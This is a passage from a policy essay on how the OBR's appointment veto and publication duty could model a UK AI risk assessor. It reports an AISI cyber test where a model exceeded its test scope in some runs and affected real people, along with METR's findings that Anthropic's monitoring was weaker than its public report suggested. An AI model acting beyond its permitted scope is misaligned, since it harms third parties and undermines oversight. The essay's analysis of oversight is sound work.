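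MPs have much less power over most public posts. A select committee may question a minister's preferred candidate at a pre-appointment hearing and publish its opinion, but the minister can ignore it. In 2016 the Education Committee declined to support Amanda Spielman as head of Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, and the education secretary appointed her anyway. A refusal by the Treasury Committee would be final. At the end of the hearing for Jonathan Haskel, the latest nominee to lead the OBR, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told him that if members did not agree to the appointment, "you have fallen at this hurdle" (Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), 15 July).

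### The veto over dismissal

The Chancellor may dismiss a member of the OBR only on grounds listed in the Act, which include long absence, bankruptcy, misconduct, a breach of the terms of appointment, and being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. Publishing an unwelcome forecast is not on the list. But some of the grounds can be interpreted broadly, and the Chancellor writes most of the terms of appointment. A chancellor looking for a pretext could probably find one, but would then have to persuade the Treasury Committee that it justified dismissal.

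This protection against dismissal may matter more than the say over appointments. When a chancellor nominates a chair, neither of them knows which forecasts will cause trouble over the next five years. But a chancellor could threaten dismissal in the week when a particular figure is about to ruin a budget. Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs* reports that in 2014 Danny Alexander, then the Chancellor's deputy at the Treasury, asked the OBR for changes to its report that went beyond correcting facts. Robert Chote, the OBR's chair, knew that the Treasury could not dismiss him on its own for refusing.

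MPs can also block a dismissal more easily than an appointment. Rejecting a nominee leaves the post empty, which harms the OBR, whereas rejecting a dismissal keeps an experienced chair in the job.

A chair can still leave without the Committee's consent. Members can resign by writing to the Chancellor, so ministers could try to make the job unbearable. A chair who wants a second term also needs the Chancellor's nomination, which the Committee can refuse but cannot make itself. A chair nearing the end of a first term therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the Treasury. An AI Act could remove that reason by allowing only a single term of perhaps seven years, but someone who understood frontier AI well when appointed might understand it much less well by the end.

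### Replacing Richard Hughes

Richard Hughes resigned as chair in December 2025, after the OBR's Budget forecast came out early. Within days a Treasury minister, James Murray, told MPs that recruitment of a successor had begun, according to Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025). The Treasury advertised the post eleven weeks later. It eventually chose Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London who had served on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates.

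| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Hughes resigns |
| 20 February 2026 | The Treasury opens recruitment |
| End of March | Applications close |
| 8 May | A panel of civil servants and one outside expert interviews Haskel |
| 19 June | The Treasury offers Haskel the post |
| 23 June | The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announces the nomination |
| 15 July | The Treasury Committee questions Haskel |
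| 16 July | The Committee publishes its consent |

The Treasury took 204 days to nominate a candidate, whom the Committee approved 23 days later. The Committee had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a member stepped down, so that the Chancellor could find someone else if it rejected the nominee. This time the Committee had three weeks' notice of the hearing. Beyond The Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) quotes the Committee's complaint about the Treasury's "leisurely approach" and its warning that a future committee could ignore any request to move quickly.

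Because the chair resigned suddenly, the Treasury could not have fully met the standard of four and a half months' notice, but it could have advertised the post before February. It seems to manage better when a term ends on schedule. According to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMT on reappointment of David Miles* (2026), Reeves nominated Miles, one of the two remaining members, for a second term on 9 July, which left the Committee time for its appraisal.

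The delay weakened the veto. The Treasury wanted a chair in place for the autumn Budget, and it has to give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a forecast. The Treasury had taken four months to get from advertisement to nomination. If the Committee had rejected Haskel in July and the Treasury had started again at the same pace, it would have nominated someone else in mid-November. Unless the Treasury had a good runner-up, MPs were choosing between appointing Haskel and leaving the post vacant.

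John Grady, a Labour member of the Committee, had anticipated this problem. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 16 June, he asked Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, whether there was a contingency plan in case the Committee withheld consent. Bell did not describe one, but replied that the OBR was working lawfully with two members and had produced its March forecasts that way. Grady objected that the OBR was not properly constituted without a chair, because the Act says it "is" to have one. A Treasury official pointed out that the Act also provides for vacancies. Under paragraph 21 of Schedule 1, a vacancy does not affect the validity of the OBR's work.

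Paragraph 21 sensibly prevents a resignation from stopping a Budget, but it also means that a minister loses little by leaving the post empty. A minister who disliked an AI assessor's chair could wait for the term to end and then take a year to nominate a replacement. An AI Act could set a deadline of, say, three months for a nomination, after which the parliamentary committee would choose an acting chair from the assessor's remaining senior members.

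### What the hearing tested

The hearing ran to 78 questions. Hillier first asked Haskel whether anyone had suggested changes to his written answers, and later asked whether anyone in government had approached him about the job. He said no to both. Asked about party membership, he recalled belonging to the Putney Labour Party when he was about 20. Grady asked what he would do if the Treasury pressed him to change a forecast or left the OBR badly short of money. Haskel said he would talk to the Treasury first, but would go to the Committee if the situation became intolerable.

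Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative, raised Haskel's earlier statement to Parliament that the government's Employment Rights Bill, which had since become law, would "subtract from growth". Haskel stood by the statement in broad terms. The OBR leaves a policy's effect on growth out of its forecast if the effect is below 0.1% of the size of the economy, and Haskel said he did not plan to raise that threshold. He agreed to judge the Act's measures together, so that a large total effect would not be left out because each part fell below the threshold. The Treasury's interview panel had not asked him about the Act.

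Those answers are a benefit of the process because MPs can quote them back to Haskel when the forecast appears. An ordinary pre-appointment hearing could have produced the same answers, but the veto also gives the Chancellor a reason not to nominate anyone who would answer badly.

### Has the Committee ever refused?

The Committee appears never to have refused consent. It approved Chote, Stephen Nickell and Graham Parker in 2010, before the veto was in law, and was content with Sir Charles Bean (Treasury Committee, 2016). In July 2025 it reported on Hughes's second term in *Re-appointment of Richard Hughes as Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Treasury Committee, 2025), and he stayed in post.

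A run of approvals could mean that the veto works, because chancellors nominate only people who will pass, or that the Committee approves anyone they nominate. We can't tell from the record which is true. Haskel's nomination is mildly encouraging, because Reeves chose someone who had publicly criticised one of the government's main laws, but she might have done so without a veto.

Labour MPs hold seven of the Committee's eleven seats, so the opposition members cannot block a Labour chancellor's nominee by themselves. Party loyalty could therefore make the veto a rubber stamp. Even so, Grady's questions in June were among the most awkward that Bell faced. MPs on select committees often value their reputation for independence, and rejecting a poor forecaster would not bring down a government. Labour's majority would matter more if a nominee divided the parties.

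Part 2 of the 2011 Act deals with this problem differently for the National Audit Office. The Prime Minister can appoint the chair of its board only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, who by long custom is an opposition MP. Removing the board's chair takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. An AI Act could similarly require a nomination to have the support of members of at least one opposition party.

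### How AISI chooses its leaders

The Treasury Committee said in September 2026 that Osborne's argument for the veto might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. The Institute for Government had argued similarly when the OBR was new, calling for a special category of public body, with a direct relationship to Parliament, for institutions that could not be credible without independence from ministers. An assessor of AI risk would fit that description better than AISI does now.

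AISI recruits its director the way the civil service recruits other senior officials. Its June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for leading about 200 staff jointly with a chief research officer. Shortlisted candidates faced a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview. The advertisement did not mention Parliament. It asked the successful candidate to stay for three years, but this was not binding on either side.

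Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in August. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who played a key part in setting up AISI. He replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Beaumont had replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the department had promoted to run its wider work on AI. AISI has had three directors in under three years.

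This system limits a minister's freedom to appoint a friend, because civil service rules require selection on merit through open competition. AISI also filled its post in under three months, much faster than the Treasury found a chair for the OBR. But a director who expects another government job afterwards has a reason not to embarrass ministers, and no committee of MPs can stop the government from moving a director who does embarrass them.

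A veto would also have to cover the people responsible for the assessments. The three people the Treasury Committee approves are also the three accountable for the OBR's forecasts. At AISI, a director, a chief research officer, a chief scientist and a chair could all plausibly claim responsibility for a finding. An AI Act would need to name the posts whose holders sign off the assessments, or ministers could avoid the veto by giving that authority to someone the committee had not approved.

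### Which committee?

The veto over OBR appointments clearly belongs with the Treasury Committee because that one committee scrutinises the Treasury. No single committee has the equivalent role for AI. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally scrutinises. The most detailed recent parliamentary work on AI safety comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose remit covers a different department. When its chair, Liam Byrne, asked about AI regulation in September 2026, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office. Earlier that month, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, also wrote to Narayan about AI safety.

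Paragraph 29 of Schedule 1 addresses part of this difficulty. If the Treasury Committee's work passes to another committee, the veto passes with it, and the Speaker of the Commons settles any dispute. The clause has rarely been needed because governments rarely reorganise the Treasury, but a similar clause would have been needed in July 2026 for a veto tied to AISI's parent department.

It would be better to give the veto to the parliamentary commission that reviewed the assessor's budget. Its members could come from all the committees with an interest in AI, and a change of department would not affect it. MPs on the Treasury Committee discuss budgets all year, so they could question Haskel closely about productivity, but the commission would first have to ask its technical advisers to assess the competence of candidates to lead an AI assessor.

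### Independence from companies

MPs could still judge whether a candidate was independent of ministers, but they would find it harder to judge independence from the AI industry, because so many people who understand frontier models have worked in it. The AI Security Institute has presented its leaders' backgrounds as a strength. Jade Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor.

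Experience like this is useful, and often necessary. Someone who has trained large models knows where developers might cut corners. But a former employee may still own shares in the company or hope to return to it. Academics can depend on companies for research grants and free computing. Some experts get their funding from donors who think AI is extremely dangerous, which could lead them to overstate the risks.

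The OBR judges the government, and the veto over its appointments was not designed to guard against influence from industry. MPs have their own reasons to stop a government from judging itself, but no comparable reason to resist a company that promises jobs in their constituencies. Ministers who want investment may be happy with an assessor who is lenient with the industry. The veto over dismissal could make matters worse, because it protects a compromised chair as well as an honest one. No MP asked about shareholdings or commercial income in Haskel's public hearing, but those questions would have to be among the most important for an AI assessor.

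A dispute in summer 2026 showed how such conflicts can arise after an appointment. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious scientific research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July officials learned that he planned to take a job at Anthropic. According to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials decided in August that he could do both jobs if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company and kept ARIA's information away from it.

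The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, but Stan reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that MPs still wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November on stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

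A veto over Clifford's original appointment could not have prevented any of this, because the conflict did not yet exist. Publicity and an angry committee chair ended it, and neither requires a veto. Officials had judged the conflict manageable, and nobody outside government could challenge them until September.

Recusal would work even less well for an AI assessor than for ARIA. A funding agency's chair can leave the room while colleagues discuss one grant. But only a handful of competing companies build frontier models, so a harsh finding about one helps the others. A chair with shares in Anthropic would have to withdraw from assessments of its rivals' models as well as its own, and could hardly sign a report comparing them.

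### Rules that could sit beside the veto

Schedule 2 of the 2011 Act is a useful starting point. Under it, the terms of appointment for the National Audit Office's non-executive members may restrict the other posts they hold, during and after their service, and the agreements they enter into. For the OBR's members, Schedule 1 provides only that the Chancellor may set "other terms". In an AI Act, Parliament's commission should write the restrictions, so that a minister eager for investment could not relax them.

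The most important rule would cover financial interests that depend on a company's future. Candidates should disclose shares, share options, grants and consultancy work to MPs before the hearing, and sell or give up any stake in a frontier developer before starting the job. Some employees of private AI companies cannot sell their shares freely, so the Act might have to let them place the shares with an independent trustee. That would be a weak remedy if they still knew what the trustee held. A candidate with a large stake that cannot be sold should probably not be appointed.

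Past employment needs a lighter rule. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would have excluded several of AISI's leaders. A gap of a year or two would be enough for the people who sign the assessments, and people who left a developer more recently could still join the technical staff. MPs could also ask candidates for examples of when they had criticised a former employer's work, and check the answers.

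Jobs after office may be the hardest part. Existing checks examine what a person did in government. When Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who launched AISI, sought to become an adviser to Anthropic, the committee that reviews such moves found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the job. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* also noted that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his specific to Anthropic rather than the whole sector. The head of an AI assessor could never get that second assurance, because their job would be to judge individual companies' models.

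A fixed ban on working for any assessed company for perhaps two years after leaving office would be clearer than a case-by-case review. But it would put off good candidates, since two years is a long time to be away from frontier AI. The assessor could pay its former leaders during the ban, which would be expensive per person but would apply to only three or four people. Anyone who acquired a new interest while in office would have to report it to the commission immediately. Concealing it would breach the terms of appointment and so be a ground for dismissal, which MPs would still have to approve.

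## Could a duty to publish apply to findings about dangerous AI?

Parliament's say over an assessor's leaders would achieve little if ministers could keep the assessor's findings secret. Section 8 of the 2011 Act prevents this at the OBR by requiring it to publish every report it makes under its main duty, lay the report before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury. The Treasury has no right to approve or edit the text, and section 8 makes no exception for secret or embarrassing material.

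Section 4(6) also requires each report to explain its main assumptions and risks. An economist who thinks the OBR is too hopeful about productivity can find the figure it used, substitute a lower one and estimate how much more the government would have to borrow. If the OBR published only its conclusion, outsiders would have to decide whether to trust it without being able to check it.

AI findings depend at least as heavily on assumptions. On 4 August 2026 AISI published a report on its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and tested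 it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a customer's model would do the same. An AI version of section 4(6) would oblige the assessor to state such conditions in every report.

### What a duty adds to a habit

AISI had no legal duty to publish details of that incident, which reflected badly on its own testing. It publishes much else by choice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology tasks, and tracks skills that an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. In June 2026, AISI released a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

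But when a body publishes by choice, outsiders cannot interpret its silence. If AISI publishes nothing about a new model, it may have found nothing alarming, run no tests, or found something that a minister preferred to keep quiet. The OBR has a list of compulsory reports, so outsiders would notice a missing one, and anyone with a sufficient interest could ask a court to order its publication. The duty also protects the OBR's leaders from private pressure, because a chair who is asked to withhold a report can reply that the law does not allow it.

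AISI's most important warning so far reached the public by a different route. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the passages, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Though "highly uncertain", they believed that unless something changed, AI could improve faster than people learned to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow.

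In a further passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham told the MPs, "I will make this letter public this afternoon", and he did. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that he had asked AISI to publish the letter, but in both accounts the decision was the Prime Minister's.

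He deserves some credit for releasing such a worrying letter the day after he received it. But the letter also supported the case he had come to make at the hearing, where he launched four principles for an international agreement on AI. Nobody can know whether he would have done the same with a letter that blamed the government's own growth plans for part of the danger, or with one that arrived in the week of a large investment by an AI company. If section 8 had applied to the letter, its publication would not have depended on his decision.

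Having a politician present the findings also caused some confusion. After reading the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham said that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says them after he has finished quoting. The report had apparently presented a politician's impression as a scientific finding. This would be less likely if the assessor published first and ministers commented afterwards.

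Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July 2026 to help it finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI had changed departments in July and directors in August, which may explain the delay. A duty to lay reports before Parliament would have guaranteed MPs some of AISI's findings while they waited, though it would not have secured the meeting.

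Section 8 covers only reports, a gap that would matter more for AI than it does for the public finances. The OBR gives the Treasury draft forecasts in the weeks before a Budget, and the Act does not require it to publish them. This does little harm, because a finished forecast has to follow. An AI assessor, however, could warn a minister by letter or in a meeting and never write a report. An AI Act should therefore say which conclusions require one. For example, if the assessor concluded that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, it might have 30 days to publish a report. Section 8 has no deadline of its own, and the Budget timetable largely makes up for that, but AI has no such timetable.

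### Findings that would help an attacker

The 2011 Act can do without exceptions partly because most of the OBR's secrets are sensitive only briefly, whereas some AI findings would stay dangerous for years. Traders could profit from seeing a forecast an hour before the Budget, for example, but the forecast is harmless soon afterwards.

Suppose testers find that phrasing questions a certain way gets a model to explain how to grow a deadly virus. Ministers, hospitals and the public need to know that the model gives this help, how much difference it makes to a novice, and how the testers measured it. They do not need the wording of the questions or the model's answers, so in most cases an assessor could publish the finding without them.

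Publishing a finding can help an attacker. If the assessor reports that one company's model gives useful answers about poisons and its rivals' models refuse, a would-be poisoner learns which model to use. When the developer can fix the fault, there is a good case for delaying publication until it has. Security researchers routinely do this with software flaws, often giving the manufacturer 90 days before they publish.

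Delaying publication makes less sense for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies that people already have, and attackers may find the weakness themselves, so a long delay would mainly harm the people trying to prepare for an attack. The assessor should publish the warning early, though it would still have to keep the method of exploiting the weakness secret.

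Even when removing the details is plainly right, it withholds the questions, answers and scoring, which are the evidence that section 4(6) is meant to make public. Without them, another laboratory could not repeat the test, and an assessor that exaggerated a danger would be harder to catch. A few outside specialists with security clearance could check the withheld material and publish their opinion of the conclusion. That would be a weaker check than open publication, but far better than none.

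### Trade secrets and the cost of redaction

Companies object to publication for commercial reasons, since an assessor that examines how a developer trains and monitors its models will learn things that competitors would like to know. When METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic, the company could withhold such information from the public.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of a report on the risks from its own models. METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm.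 They thought Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. This error will matter more as models improve, because their limited capability will no longer keep the risk low and Anthropic will have to depend more on catching bad behaviour.

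Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review too, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it removed nothing. Readers could therefore learn that the hidden examples made the monitoring look worse, but they could not judge how serious the examples were or whether METR had read too much into them.

Readers lost more information in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

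That reason concerns safety as well as commerce. If faster AI development is part of the danger, publishing one company's methods for speeding up research could increase the risk that the assessor is warning about. But the redactions also protect the company from competitors, and perhaps from criticism, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut.

METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what it showed. Outside scientists would be most useful for evidence of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, had argued for giving it to them in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators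 publish their evidence, competing companies can learn from one another's safety work, independent scientists can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on an earlier incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used.

Even a summary that is accurate word for word can mislead. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor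 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A statutory assessor should not let companies decide what to remove. Under British freedom of information law, a public body may withhold a trade secret only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it, and the requester can appeal to an independent commissioner. An AI Act could similarly let a company object to a passage and give its reasons, but leave the decision to the assessor, with a quick appeal to a tribunal. The company would need a chance to appeal before publication, because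 disclosing a secret can't be undone.

### Classified intelligence

AISI also handles government secrets. It works with Britain's national security agencies to identify emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An assessor might learn from the agencies that a hostile state had stolen a model, or that criminals were using one to plan an attack. Publishing the details could expose the source.

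The 2011 Act barely addresses this problem. Under section 9(4), the OBR's right to government information is subject to any law that restricts disclosure, so ministers can keep some secrets from the OBR. An AI assessor without access to intelligence could publish everything it knew, but it might badly misjudge how people were misusing models. Giving it access and restricting what it could publish would be better.

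Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already works this way. It is a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies under the Justice and Security Act 2013. It sends each report to the Prime Minister before publication. After consulting the Committee, the Prime Minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work. The Committee must state in the published report whether anything has been left out.

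This system's weakness is that the Prime Minister has no deadline for clearing reports. In October 2019 the Committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian activity in Britain. He had not cleared it when Parliament was dissolved for an election the following month, and the public did not see it until July 2020. An AI Act that copied this procedure without adding a time limit would give ministers back the power that section 8 took from them.

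### Annexes, delays and declarations

An assessor could publish a summary and send the rest to a parliamentary committee in a confidential annex, so that someone outside government would read the full version. The committee would be most useful for checking that the summary gave the same conclusion as the annex, with the same confidence. A committee that had seen both versions of Anthropic's estimate could have asked why only one mentioned a plausible factor above two.

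But MPs who have read an annex cannot tell anyone what is in it. A minister could reply to critics that the committee had seen the evidence, and its members would struggle to explain why they were still worried. Most would also need technical help to understand the material. The parliamentary commission that approved the assessor's leaders could receive most annexes, helped by security-cleared advisers. Annexes containing intelligence could go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already handle such material.

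A delay with a fixed end gives the public the full text eventually. It suits faults that a developer can repair and many trade secrets, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. Instructions for making a pathogen should instead stay in an annex for as long as they are dangerous. The assessor should announce the release date when it publishes the summary, and ministers should not be able to postpone it. A long delay can still make a finding useless, because after a year companies may have replaced the model with a stronger one.

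The easiest remedy is to declare that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret, but readers at least knew where the gaps were. Because METR had declared the redactions, Byrne was able to raise them with the Prime Minister on 30 November.

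A declaration that material has been removed cannot replace the missing evidence, as METR's November report shows, but there is almost no good reason to omit one. The law could require a declaration for every removal, stating the reason, who asked for the removal and whether it affected the conclusion. The assessor might have to keep the reason vague for some intelligence, but it should still not be allowed to publish a report that looks complete when it is not.

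An annex or a delay could accompany the declaration, depending on what the assessor had removed. The overall conclusion should always be public, including any judgement that a model is too dangerous to release. Otherwise a minister or a company could use secrecy rules to suppress the most important finding.

### How the OBR released its forecast early

Each of these exceptions requires the assessor to keep some information secret. The OBR failed to do this on 26 November 2025, when it had to keep information secret for a few hours.

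The OBR was due to publish its forecast when the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, finished her Budget speech. That morning it loaded the document onto its website, expecting it to stay hidden until someone released it. But the web address followed the same pattern as those of earlier forecasts, so outsiders could guess it. Somebody had been trying the address since shortly after 5am, and at 11:35 it worked. Within minutes Reuters was reporting the main figures, almost an hour before Reeves began speaking. By the time the OBR removed the file, shortly after noon, people had opened it 43 times from 32 internet addresses.

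The OBR's non-executive members investigated, with advice from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. They found two faults in how the OBR had set up its website. Add-on software gave the file a public address that bypassed the log-in check, and the server did not block direct access to it. The investigators ruled out a hostile cyberattack and found no sign that anyone at the OBR had helped. The faults existed before the November forecast, and someone had also opened the March 2025 forecast before its release. The investigators called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's history and said ultimate responsibility lay with its leadership over many years.

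They published their report on 1 December, five days after the Budget. Hughes resigned the same day, saying he took full responsibility and wanted the organisation to be able to move on. Section 8 did not require the OBR to publish the report, because a website failure is not a finding about the public finances. The OBR chose to describe its mistake in public, as AISI did after its cyber tests. An AI Act should make such disclosure compulsory, because an assessor would face the most pressure to keep quiet about a failure that exposed a company's secrets or harmed a third party.

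The early release embarrassed the government and gave some traders a head start, but the OBR had planned to publish the whole document that afternoon anyway. If an AI assessor mistakenly posted instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards, removing them half an hour later would not undo the damage.

Attackers already target AI evaluators. In March 2026 thieves stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. The exposed connection was much the same kind of error as the OBR's, because in both cases a small organisation did not know that outsiders could reach part of its system.

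An AI assessor should never put a confidential annex on the system it uses for publishing, even in a hidden folder. It should also keep annexes off the computers it uses to test models. AISI's cyber tests showed that a model with internet access could go beyond its task and affect outsiders, and a model that could reach the assessor's files might do something similar there. The safest course is to hold fewer secrets that could be stolen. For example, testers may not need to save a full copy of a model's dangerous instructions to establish that it gives them.

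Hughes's resignation could make the head of a future AI assessor too quick to remove paragraphs they are unsure about publishing. He lost his job because a document came out too early, and officials rarely lose theirs for keeping something secret too long. Parliament could counter this by making publication the default, requiring a written reason for each removal, and asking the outside reviewers to report on what the assessor had withheld unnecessarily.

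## Does publishing forecasts change what governments do?

An assessor changes what a government does only if somebody acts on its reports. The OBR's forecasts have forced chancellors to rethink several budgets, but ministers have also ignored its warnings for years. Comparing these cases is probably the best guide to how an AI assessor would fare. Forecast accuracy comes first, because lenders and voters have little reason to act on figures they do not believe.

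### Forecast errors before and after 2010

The fullest comparison is a 2023 working paper in which the OBR checked 27 of its forecasts, made over 13 years, against the actual results. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report October 2023* (2023) explains that the paper also compared them with forecasts from outside economists, other European official bodies, and the Treasury in the 20 years before 2010. According to a later ministerial answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the paper found that the OBR was about as accurate as outside forecasters, and that its forecasts of borrowing and GDP (the size of the economy) were typically more accurate than the Treasury's had been.

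Richard Hughes, who commissioned the paper as chair of the OBR, broke down these averages in February 2026 at the first hearing of *The OBR* (2026), the Treasury Committee's inquiry into the OBR's first 15 years. He said the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury in the first three years of a forecast, but "wider of the mark" in the fourth and fifth. Chancellors have usually set their fiscal targets for those later years, so the OBR's forecasts have been weakest in the years that matter most to them.

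Hughes gave two reasons. One was productivity, which the OBR kept expecting to recover after the 2008 financial crisis. Sir Robert Chote, the first chair, thought he must have cut the productivity forecast four times. Each time, the OBR had to weigh a few bad recent years against decades in which the economy had grown by about 2% a year, and it repeatedly gave too much weight to the earlier decades. The November 2025 cut brought the OBR back into line with the Bank of England.

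The other reason was that the OBR had to build its forecasts on the government's stated spending plans, and governments tend to plan tight budgets for years four and five and then loosen them. According to Hughes, this accounted for all of the recent net error in borrowing forecasts that far ahead, because the other errors cancelled out. Chote called the resulting underestimate of borrowing "a feature and not a bug", since Parliament had asked for a forecast of where current policy would lead. The OBR now has a legal right to substitute its own figure for departmental spending when it doubts the government's. Hughes expects this to improve the forecasts, but Chote worries that guessing what future governments will spend would draw the OBR into politics.

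Yuan Yang, a Labour member of the Committee, suggested that the OBR's five-year-ahead forecasts had been less accurate than the Treasury forecasts they replaced. Hughes replied that forecasting had been easy in the 2000s, when growth was always between 2.5% and 2.75%, whereas the OBR had faced a pandemic and an energy crisis. Both points are fair, but nobody can know how the Treasury would have forecast the years after 2010, so the comparison can't show how much the reform improved accuracy.

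Chote never expected the OBR to be better at forecasting the economy, because everyone works from much the same public data. He thought the old bias lay in less visible judgements, especially the Treasury's persistently optimistic estimates of corporation tax from the financial sector. Taking the forecast away from ministers dealt with that kind of bias, but the OBR still overestimated productivity growth, as did many economists. An AI assessor that recruited most of its staff from a few laboratories could likewise be wrong for years, even if no minister interfered.

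### Borrowing costs and the cross-country studies

In the largest claim for the OBR's effect, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) estimated that Britain saves £37 billion to £55 billion a year in interest. Their paper, *The OBR*, was the Resolution Foundation think tank's submission to the inquiry. It drew on academic studies in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent fiscal institution (a public body like the OBR), lowered a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They multiplied those percentages by Britain's gross government debt, which works out at about £3.1 trillion.

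That estimate overstates what the OBR achieves by itself. The studies that Curtice and colleagues cite are mainly about fiscal rules, which Britain has had since 1997, 13 years before it had the OBR. The calculation also applies the saving to the whole debt at once. A government pays a new interest rate only on new borrowing and on old debt as it falls due, so a change in rates takes many years to affect the whole debt. Britain pays a little over £100 billion a year in debt interest, so the estimate implies that the bill would otherwise be a third to a half higher, which is a lot to credit to fiscal rules that chancellors keep rewriting.

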